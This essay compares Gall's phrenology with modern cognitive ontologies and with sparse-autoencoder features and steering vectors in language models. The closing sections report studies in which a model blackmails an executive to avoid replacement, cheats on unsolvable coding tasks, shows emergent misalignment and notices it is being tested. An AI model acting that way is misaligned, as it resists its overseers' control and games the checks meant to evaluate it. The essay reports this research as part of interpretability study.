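Researchers today use a much better vocabulary than Gall's, but they can still build the assumptions behind their terms into their results. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. This seemingly descriptive phrase assumes that the task isolates a single process called working memory. In the popular n-back task, for example, a person watches a series of items and responds when one matches the item shown a fixed number of steps earlier. Authors called it a working memory task in 99 abstracts, although other researchers had seriously questioned whether it measures working memory well.

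Researchers who subtract one condition from another assume that they can add one mental step to a task and leave all the others unchanged. Poldrack and Yarkoni think this assumption is false in many cases and perhaps most. If people have to press a button whenever a picture appears, they will also look at the pictures differently. If they have to remember more items, some will start to worry about failing. The difference in brain activity between the two conditions then includes the effects of attention or anxiety, and the researcher may report all of it as movement or memory.

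Large databases inherit these names. Researchers can use Neurosynth to find that a region is associated more with "inhibition" than with "pain", but not to find a function that no author has named. Two recent studies show how a vocabulary becomes standard. *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* interprets its maps with 125 terms, and *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* uses 124. Both use the Neurosynth terms that also appear in a public list called the Cognitive Atlas, ranging from "attention" and "emotion" to "eating", "fear" and "anxiety". The second study's stated reason for using the list is to avoid selection bias. A shared list stops researchers from choosing terms that suit their results, but any bias in the list now affects everyone who uses it.

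Researchers studying AI systems have begun to work in a similar order. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 46 tasks into four domains of human cognition before comparing the artificial neurons that models use for those tasks.

### Attempts to rebuild the list

A cognitive ontology is a list of the mental functions assumed to exist and the relations between them. Every theory of the mind implies one, but the term came into wide use after Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that the existing lists did not fit the results of brain imaging. Naming pictures, reading braille and deciding whether two words rhyme activate some of the same regions, though the tasks seem to have little in common. Price and Friston proposed giving each region a label general enough to cover everything that activates it. For one region towards the back of the brain,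 they suggested "sensorimotor integration". If the label is right, researchers can infer sensorimotor integration from activity in that region.

Klein, in *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses*, objects that such abstract labels are unlikely to be of much interest for understanding cognition. This seems right, at least for the example, because people integrate sensation and movement when they read aloud, catch a ball or thread a needle, and we learn very little about any of these activities from the label. Gall's faculties were so specific that carrying out any one of them required most of a mind. A label that fits every task has the opposite fault of being too general, so no result could count against it.

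The Cognitive Atlas, which Poldrack and others developed, is a more cautious project. Poldrack and Yarkoni compare psychology with molecular biology, where researchers can look up a protein's number in a database and be sure they mean the same molecule. Psychologists have nothing similar for "working memory". The Atlas records definitions of mental concepts and the relations between them, and it keeps the concepts separate from the tasks researchers use to measure them. This makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't settle them, because people can carefully define a concept that corresponds to nothing in the brain, as Spurzheim did.

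Other researchers have tried to derive the list from the scans. Ellie Beam and colleagues at Stanford analysed more than 18,000 imaging papers published over 25 years. Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022) describes how they used software to collect over 1,600 terms for mental functions, along with the brain structures that appeared in the same papers. They grouped the structures into circuits and assigned each circuit the terms most distinctively associated with it. For their main comparison they chose six groups, which they named memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language.

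Beam's team compared this list with the Research Domain Criteria, a framework that the US National Institute of Mental Health created in 2009 to guide research on mental disorders. Experts had drawn up its six domains, which include threats and other negative experiences, rewards, and arousal. Beam's groups matched particular circuits more consistently than the experts' domains did. None of Beam's groups was for emotion, and terms for emotion were spread among the circuits for memory, reward and cognition.

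That challenges the old division between thinking and feeling, which the experts had kept. But Beam's method could only regroup words already in the papers. If all 18,000 papers had been about Gall's faculties, the same software would have sorted faculties such as pride, cunning and firmness into six groups. It might have shown that pride and vanity belong together, but it could not have produced the idea of working memory.

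Quah, Jo and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (2025) by working with whole maps of brain activity rather than words. They collected 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying patterns that can be mixed in different proportions to reproduce the data. In one version, they sorted the maps into the experts' domains and gave each domain its own pattern. In another, they derived the groups from the maps themselves and found eight. They also tried both versions with an extra pattern that all the tasks could share.

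The groups derived from the maps fitted better than the experts' domains. Movement and sensation fitted well as a single domain, but "cognitive systems" split into several patterns, including separate ones for attention and working memory. Because a model has an advantage on the data used to build it, the team built theirs from only 37 of the maps and tested it on the other 47. In that test, the version with eight groups and a shared pattern did better on most measures and tied with the experts' domains plus a shared pattern on one. Groups derived from the maps also did better on 36 maps reconstructed from Neurosynth.

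A list derived from scans can be biased by the choice of tasks. This analysis removed the bias from experts' opinions about how to group the tasks, but not the bias from what researchers find convenient to do with a person lying in a scanner. The shared pattern was strongest in visual areas, and Quah and colleagues think this is partly because most experiments in scanners use pictures or text on a screen. The only two maps that did not contribute to the pattern came from people pressing a button when they heard a sound. The experts' domain of arousal could not appear at all, because none of the 84 maps came from a task that tested it. Even the best model did not fit very well.

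*Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, a follow-up by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues first posted in 2025, analysed scans of individuals rather than group averages. Models derived from the data again outperformed the experts' domains, in two separate samples. They also did so on measures of behaviour, including those of people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Behaviour is a separate kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of scanners. But the datasets differed on whether the better model should include a general pattern, so the follow-up is stronger evidence that the experts' list needs changing than for any particular replacement.

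### Whether there is a right list to find

The psychologist William Uttal doubted that these repairs could succeed. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), in a passage that Poldrack and Yarkoni quote, he compares psychologists with butterfly collectors. The collectors' job is fairly simple because they can catch and sort physical objects. Psychologists have few such objects to guide them, and Uttal complains that they invent mental components "ad lib and ad hoc" without asking whether precise definitions are plausible.

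Uttal's complaint applies to much of the research on "working memory tasks", and a larger database does not answer it. It is less convincing as a claim that no adequate list of faculties is possible. Experiments led psychologists to change their account of attention several times between the 1950s and the 1990s, which would be hard to explain if they were inventing components at will. Poldrack and Yarkoni treat the complaint as a description of work that still needs to be done.

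*How to build a cognitive ontology*, a recent philosophical paper, gives up the search for a single correct list of mental capacities. It relies on an argument by Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver that studying the brain doesn't provide a neutral way to choose between lists. Two circuits may count as different mechanisms when a researcher describes them in detail and as the same mechanism when she describes them more abstractly. Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends and its surroundings begin. To make either decision, they first need some idea of the capacity they want to explain, so they can't identify the capacities from the brain alone.

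The paper proposes starting with tasks and naming the functions last. For example, a researcher would collect all the tasks that people use to study working memory and group them in several ways, such as by their history, by the brain activity they produce and by how similar experts think they are. She would then weigh these groupings according to her purpose. A made-up example with five tasks produces two groups, one for holding information and one for manipulating it. A doctor trying to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease might weigh the evidence differently and get different groups.

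This is a sensible way to prevent a word like "memory" from hiding differences between tasks. But a phrenologist's list of faculties could also be useful if it helped an employer describe job applicants well, even though the brain contains no organ of firmness. The paper accepts that its lists are tools and denies that cognition has natural divisions. Someone who uses a list as a tool in this way can't also cite it as evidence about the brain's components.

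Other researchers defend the present vocabulary as a good enough place to start. Some of their evidence comes from decoding, in which a program learns to tell from a scan what a person was doing. Poldrack and colleagues trained a program that identified, with more than 80 per cent accuracy, which of eight tasks a person was performing, having learned only from other people's brains. A later program, choosing among 26 kinds of task condition, was right more than half the time, and when it was wrong it had often confused similar tasks from different studies. These results are impressive but offer little support for any list of functions. A program could presumably also learn to distinguish someone deciding whether to give to a beggar from someone doing sums, but that would not show that benevolence is a faculty.

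*Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* (2020) reports a more demanding test. Adults under 40 performed twelve tasks in a scanner. The researchers first looked only at performance and found that four underlying abilities accounted for it best. They then looked for a similar structure in the brain activity and found four matching networks. A consistent map was not enough, because tasks in the same group had to resemble one another and differ from tasks in the other groups. The researchers chose tasks they expected to draw on different abilities, and a different twelve might have produced a different four. But the groups could have failed to appear in the performance or the brain activity.

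Phrenologists could have tried half of this test without a scanner. They could have measured how much the same people saved, collected and stole, and checked whether those who did a lot of one also did a lot of the others. If misers were no more likely than anyone else to collect or steal, phrenologists would have had reason to doubt that acquisitiveness was a single faculty before looking for its organ.

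## How features in neural networks are found and named

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have much better data than phrenologists would have had even with a brain scanner. A network is a program, so researchers can record every number it computes, run it again on the same text, and change a single number to see what effect that has. But someone still has to decide which patterns to treat as units and what to call them.

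### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each updating it. The model uses the final version of the list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The versions in between are the model's internal activity. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in several of the experiments below, each list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers.

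Just as two numbers give a position on a map, 2,304 numbers give a position in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A feature is usually a direction in that space. The further the activity at a token extends in that direction, the more active the feature is.

Each layer also contains neurons, simple units that each compute one number. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

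A network can store more features than it has dimensions because most features are absent most of the time. Suppose it has only one number to store two features, "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". It can use positive values for French and negative values for dogs. A later step that ignores negative numbers can detect French, and one that flips the sign first can detect dogs. Errors occur only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two values partly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that these errors become negligible as the two features become rarer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a network can fit a great many directions that overlap only slightly. A neuron then lies partly along many of these directions and responds a little to each of their features.

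Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the network has a separate, non-overlapping direction for every feature but those directions don't line up with individual neurons.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

If the activity at each token is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers can try to recover the list from a large sample of activity. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. Its encoder takes the activity at one token, x, and computes a strength for each direction in a dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂:

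x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, z₁ to zₘ are their strengths, which are mostly zero and never negative, and b is a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder also learns. The dictionary is much larger than the space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. They give the standard objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

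L = average over all x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

The first term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and the corresponding numbers in x̂. In the second term, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all the strengths, and λ is a number the researcher chooses to set how much each unit of strength adds to L. If using one more direction at a strength of 2 would lower the reconstruction error by 3, using it lowers L when λ is below 1.5 and raises L when λ is higher. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions for every token. Many recent versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit. The TopK version, for example, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

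No human concept appears in L, which is an advantage over Gall's method. But researchers have to assume that the directions that minimise L are the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, so that they knew the true directions. They built the data from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size. Some directions were common and most were rare, as in real networks. Each of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent in an easier version in which every direction was equally common. Nobody knows whether real networks pack their features this tightly,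 but the test shows that a good reconstruction is poor evidence of a correct dictionary.

Autoencoders also reconstruct the activity of real networks incompletely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million directions. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

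### Two routes to a name

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for what that direction supposedly represents in the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends separating the two, as philosophers separate a representation's vehicle from its content. An autoencoder finds only the directions, so someone has to propose what each one represents.

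Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of linking a direction to a name. In one, which they call reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into components and then ask what each one does. They run the network on a large collection of text, find the passages in which a feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) illustrate this with passages that include one about childhood memories and one about the rewards of a career. The language model labels the feature "Personal experiences or opinions".

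In concept-based interpretability, researchers name a concept before they look for its direction. A researcher who wants a direction for French collects some passages in French and some in other languages, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the passage as French if the total is high enough. The weights define the direction. Researchers can also find a direction by subtraction. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers recorded a model's activity when a prompt asked about one concept and subtracted the model's average activity for a hundred other concepts.

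Gall usually worked in the second order, starting with a trait that already had a name and then looking for its bump. A researcher could probably train a probe for benevolence in the same way, and it might separate kind passages from unkind ones very well. But this would not show that the network has a component for benevolence, just as the imaginary brain scans of people giving coins to beggars would not have shown that the brain has one. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, which the network may not use, and that they can find only the concepts researchers think to look for. A probe still has one big advantage over Gall's method of feeling skulls, because the researcher can test it on new passages and count the mistakes.

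Gall sometimes found a bump first and named its faculty later, as when a clergyman suggested love of offspring to explain a bump that had puzzled him. A language model that labels features has a similar task. It has to identify what a set of examples has in common, using concepts that people already write about. Researchers can replace a bad label without changing the feature, but if they choose a bad concept for a probe, they have to train a new one, because the probe's direction depends on that concept.

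### How researchers score a label

A label amounts to a prediction of when a feature will be active. To test it, researchers give the label to another language model along with new passages and ask it to predict the feature's activity. In simulation scoring, the model estimates how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real values. In detection scoring, the model only has to identify the passages where the feature is active.

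The choice of passages matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature labelled "deception" that is active in 1,000 passages. Of the 200 passages with the strongest activations, 180 involve deception, so a researcher who reads only those will think the label is excellent. But only 300 of all 1,000 passages involve deception, which means that the label fits just 120 of the 800 weaker activations. The collection also contains 5,000 deceptive passages altogether, and the feature is silent in 4,700 of them. Two standard measures describe the problem:

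precision = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30 per cent

recall = 300 ÷ 5,000 = 6 per cent

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of deceptive passages in which the feature is active. Researchers often combine them into one score, F1, which is high only if both are high. This feature's F1 is 0.10 out of a possible 1.

A detection test could miss all this. Suppose the collection has a million passages, and the test uses 100 of the feature's strongest activations and 100 random passages in which the feature is inactive. A perfect judge of deception would be right about some 90 of the first hundred and nearly all of the second, because fewer than one in 200 of the inactive passages is deceptive. The label would score about 95 per cent. If the first hundred came from all 1,000 activations instead, the score would drop to about 65 per cent, which would reveal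 the low precision but not the low recall.

Labels vary widely in quality. Feldhus and Kopf report that when researchers had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more in simulation, where 1 is perfect. Labels for autoencoder features do better, at least on easier tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled every feature of two autoencoders, each with about 32,000, and scored each label on 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not. The average detection score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Random guessing would be right for about half of the passages.

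Researchers can measure recall accurately only if they know every passage to which the label should apply. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore studied features for the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. For each letter, they compared the best-matching autoencoder feature with a linear probe. No autoencoder did as well as the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders that used few features at a time, and low precision and high recall in those that used many. But Sharkey and colleagues mention a feature that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official human labels in a standard dataset.

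Reading only the sentences that activate a direction most strongly can make even a meaningless direction look meaningful. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and others on BERT, an early language model. People looked at sets of sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated one of the model's own units, and in 82 per cent of the sets that most activated a random direction. For sentences chosen at random, the figure was 14 per cent. So the patterns were mostly real, but people found them about as often for random directions, which nobody had reason to think the model used. One unit received three confident but incompatible descriptions when its top sentences came from three different collections of text.

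### Features that split and absorb one another

A label may be accurate even though the feature it describes exists only because of how someone set up the autoencoder. One important choice is the size of the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks, which a larger dictionary replaces with separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. The same paper cites a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represented anything new. The rest represented the same information as the old features, but with fewer active at a time.

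Spurzheim had no rule for when to stop dividing faculties, and researchers who train autoencoders don't have one either. The training objective, L, doesn't provide one, because it can favour further splitting even when the data has no more sources to separate. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and others on artificial data that came from two sources. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions achieved a lower value of L than the best dictionary of two.

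Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem. They found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to recognize, and either the pair or a single combined feature might be more useful, depending on the purpose. This seems right, as long as nobody treats the number of features as the number of concepts in the network.

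The researchers are more worried about what they call absorption. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active for a series of such words but not for "short". The autoencoder had a separate feature for "short", whose direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. Switching it off had almost no effect once they had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

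The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose 25 per cent of words start with S, 5 per cent are the word "short", and each feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is active. If both features are active for "short", they add 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average sum of strengths. If the "short" feature takes over the S direction for that word and the S feature is inactive, they add 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption gives a lower L. Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial features with these frequencies. The autoencoder recovered all the features when they occurred independently, but produced the absorbed version when the rarer feature occurred only together with the more common one, as "short" does with S.

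According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such objectives, absorption is a kind of splitting in which one piece covers whatever the others leave out. The S feature has come to represent words that start with S and have no feature of their own. A label writer who sees only the strongest activations will miss the exceptions.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained. In the worst cases the average rate was around 35 per cent, though Shi and colleagues point out that the measurement depends on hand-set thresholds and that nobody has estimated how many of the cases are false alarms. The tests cover only spelling, but absorption should affect any general concept that has common special cases. For example, a feature for lying could fail to activate on exactly those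 lies that are common enough to have their own features.

The 2025 paper on Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, proposes a remedy. These autoencoders have to reconstruct the network's activity using only the first part of the dictionary, then a larger part, and so on. The first part is too small to hold many special cases, so general features are more likely to stay intact. Shi and colleagues object that this method builds a hierarchy into the dictionary in advance and doesn't show that the network uses the same one.

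### Different runs, different dictionaries

Before training, the software fills the encoder and decoder with random numbers that depend on a starting value called the seed. If an autoencoder finds the network's own units, the seed should make little difference to the final dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with more features, trained on Llama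 3 8B, a model about fifty times the size, the figure was 30 per cent. They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had very good ones. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary was active for short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that the country-name feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

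Training a sparse autoencoder on more data helps, but label scores don't show how much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activity with a full version trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well as the full version, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched features in the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Label scores didn't rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less.

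Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of the method so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the seed, and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other dictionaries. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of them. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, perhaps because the dictionaries were half the size, the network was different, and only the decoder directions had to match.

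The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Labels for unstable features were more often about trivial patterns. Of these labels, 39 per cent contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features.

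Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the space in every run, even though the individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Two surveyors can agree about the shape of a field while one measures it north and east and the other measures along the hedge and away from it. If the network uses a whole region and has no preferred directions within it, the directions each autoencoder finds depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data, although they don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

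This supports the idea that autoencoders find something real, but it does little to justify the labels, because researchers label single directions. For example, Shi and colleagues describe work on Llama 3.1 8B, which appears to represent years along a curve. Most of the dictionaries tested in that work covered the curve with some features for particular decades and others for particular final digits. Even if every label were correct, someone reading them would not learn that the model arranges the years along a curve.

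Other defenders try to make the dictionaries agree. The older type of autoencoder, with the penalty in the formula above, is already very stable. Fewer than 1 per cent of its features were unstable in the tests on GPT-2, but its reconstructions were worse than TopK's. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction during training, so that the autoencoder has fewer ways to reach an equally good result. This made dictionaries from different seeds more alike for both types of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activity nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. They also found that longer training alone is not enough, since about 8 per cent of the features in their main setting were unstable even after ten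 billion tokens.

Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for a single correct dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and control it. But a dictionary chosen because it is useful, like a list of mental functions chosen for the same reason, is not evidence about the system's components.

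### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers, and it cannot do anything useful. If features from such a model receive good labels, those labels can't be evidence of anything the model has learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of several sizes with versions whose numbers had been replaced by random ones of a similar overall size. One version kept the trained lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the start, and another randomized those too. They trained autoencoders on all the versions, sampled 100 features from each, and had a language model write and test labels for them. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones.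 In a control in which a word had a different random list of numbers each time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network initially represents the word "dog" the same way each time, so some direction is likely to be active mainly for "dog". The label "dog" would then be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues say that an average label score can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained networks, and that their results don't show that autoencoders fail on them.

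Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder at random values, and in a third they let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came similarly close on tests of how well single features detect concepts and how well researchers can use them to edit the model's answers.

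These results are less damaging than they look. Only the third version matched full training on label scores, and its directions were not very random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still turn enough to reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. Training also makes a difference on some tests. Shi and colleagues cite one in which researchers tried to control a particular behaviour by changing only a few features, and an autoencoder with a fixed random decoder did much worse than a trained one.

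Stability is another such test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, and the share of stable features fell sharply even though many labels still scored well. A feature's reappearance across autoencoder runs is therefore some evidence that the language model's training produced it, but not that its label is correct. The "deception" feature from the invented example could appear in all 96 autoencoders and still fail to activate on 94 per cent of deceptive passages.

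## Do names such as deception and fear repeat Gall's error?

A researcher could find a feature that turns up in every dictionary, give it a label that predicts its activity perfectly, and still be wrong about how the network works. The worry is greatest when the label is a word such as "fear" or "deception", which comes from the same vocabulary as Gall's faculties. Spelled out, the charge is:

1. Researchers take names such as deception, fear and evil from folk psychology.
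2. Almost any vocabulary that correlates loosely with what a network does will match some pattern in its activity.
3. A match therefore doesn't show that the network's operations divide where the words do.
4. An explanation that relies on the name, such as "the model lied because its deception feature was active", may only rename the behaviour.

Each of these claims has a reasonable reply, and the replies work better for some names than for others.

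### Whether the word or the feature came first

Some researchers do begin with a word, as Gall usually did. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes software that needs only the name of a character trait, such as "evil", and a description of it. The software writes prompts that lead a model to answer in an evil way and others that lead it not to, and records the model's internal activity during the answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

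v = average activity in evil answers − average activity in the other answers

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied a similar method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. In each story a character felt the emotion, but the text never named it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Their list includes "proud", "kind", "greedy" and "stubborn", which are close to Gall's faculties of pride, benevolence, sense of property and firmness.

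Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, worked in the opposite order. They were studying how training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training, strengthened each in turn, and kept the ten that most affected misbehaviour. They named those ten last, after reading the passages that activated them.

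The researchers called the strongest feature "toxic persona", but other names include "understatement", "scathing review" and "sarcasm in fiction", which a list of vices would not include. So this method can find features that a researcher who starts with the word "evil" would miss. But the researchers chose the ten features with a grader that looked for malicious intent and for illegal or unethical suggestions, and they described them in ordinary words with the help of another model. Training the autoencoder first keeps the researchers' everyday concepts from shaping the features, but those concepts still affect which of the 2.1 million features get attention and what people call them.

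A better reply to the charge is that learning human categories helps a language model predict text. Nothing about how brains develop guarantees a part for each word people use to describe character, but a language model learns by predicting what people write, and people use these words to write about one another. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the difference will better predict what each of them writes.

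Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found more direct evidence. They looked for persona features again in four openly available models, then searched a million web documents from a public training dataset for likely sources of the features that affected behaviour. Many of the documents they found were stories about villains and domination.

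In people, cruelty, greed and contempt for the law may have separate causes. But stories often give them to the same characters, so grouping them would help a network that learns from stories. Everyday vocabulary is part of what a language model has to learn, which considerably weakens the charge that describing the model with everyday names repeats Gall's error. The network probably represents villainy somehow, though it may assemble it from smaller units rather than use it as a single unit.

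### A method that always finds something

Subtracting one average from another nearly always gives some direction. Anthropic notes that its software can in principle extract a vector for any trait, given a definition. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another team used the same procedure to extract ten vectors for the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists often use to describe personality. The software would also produce a vector from Spurzheim's definition of philoprogenitiveness, and adding it would probably make a model write fondly about children. These results would be no more evidence of a faculty than a successful probe for benevolence would be.

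A clever enough probe could find a concept in a network that doesn't have it. The blogger Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, illustrates this with a mind-reader who knows German. By noting how a person's brain reacts to each combination of letters, the mind-reader could pick out the German verbs that the person sees, even if the person can't recognize a German verb. The knowledge of German is in the mind-reader's method. Researchers deliberately keep their probes simple to avoid this problem.

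A match is therefore easy to get, but researchers can reject it, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with one of their own. They tested whether the model keeps a lasting record of how a character feels, even while the character talks about something else. They trained a probe on several kinds of conversation to identify which of fifteen emotions the character felt. Its accuracy was between 39 and 83 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and they suspected that it had learned quirks of the training conversations.

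The main emotion vectors did better. In one test, researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, though the user sounded equally cheerful in both messages. A vector that tracked only frightened wording would not have responded to the dose.

### What steering adds

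Steering is a stronger test than matching because the researcher changes the feature and watches what follows. At some layer, the researcher replaces the model's activity x with

x + αv

where v is the vector and α sets the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents this as a way to find out whether a direction that a probe has found influences the model's behaviour. Gall had nothing like it. He could compare the heads of brawlers and cowards, but he couldn't enlarge a coward's organ of courage to see whether the man would start a fight.

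Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in a fictional company where it works as an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at a twentieth of the typical size of the activity in that layer, raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. The "calm" vector did the reverse. Adding it lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent. (The team used an earlier version of the model because the final one was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone.)

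The same vectors affected cheating on seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of trials when the team strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and in about 70 per cent when they strongly increased it. In one transcript with the vector increased, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so the vector affects more than tone.

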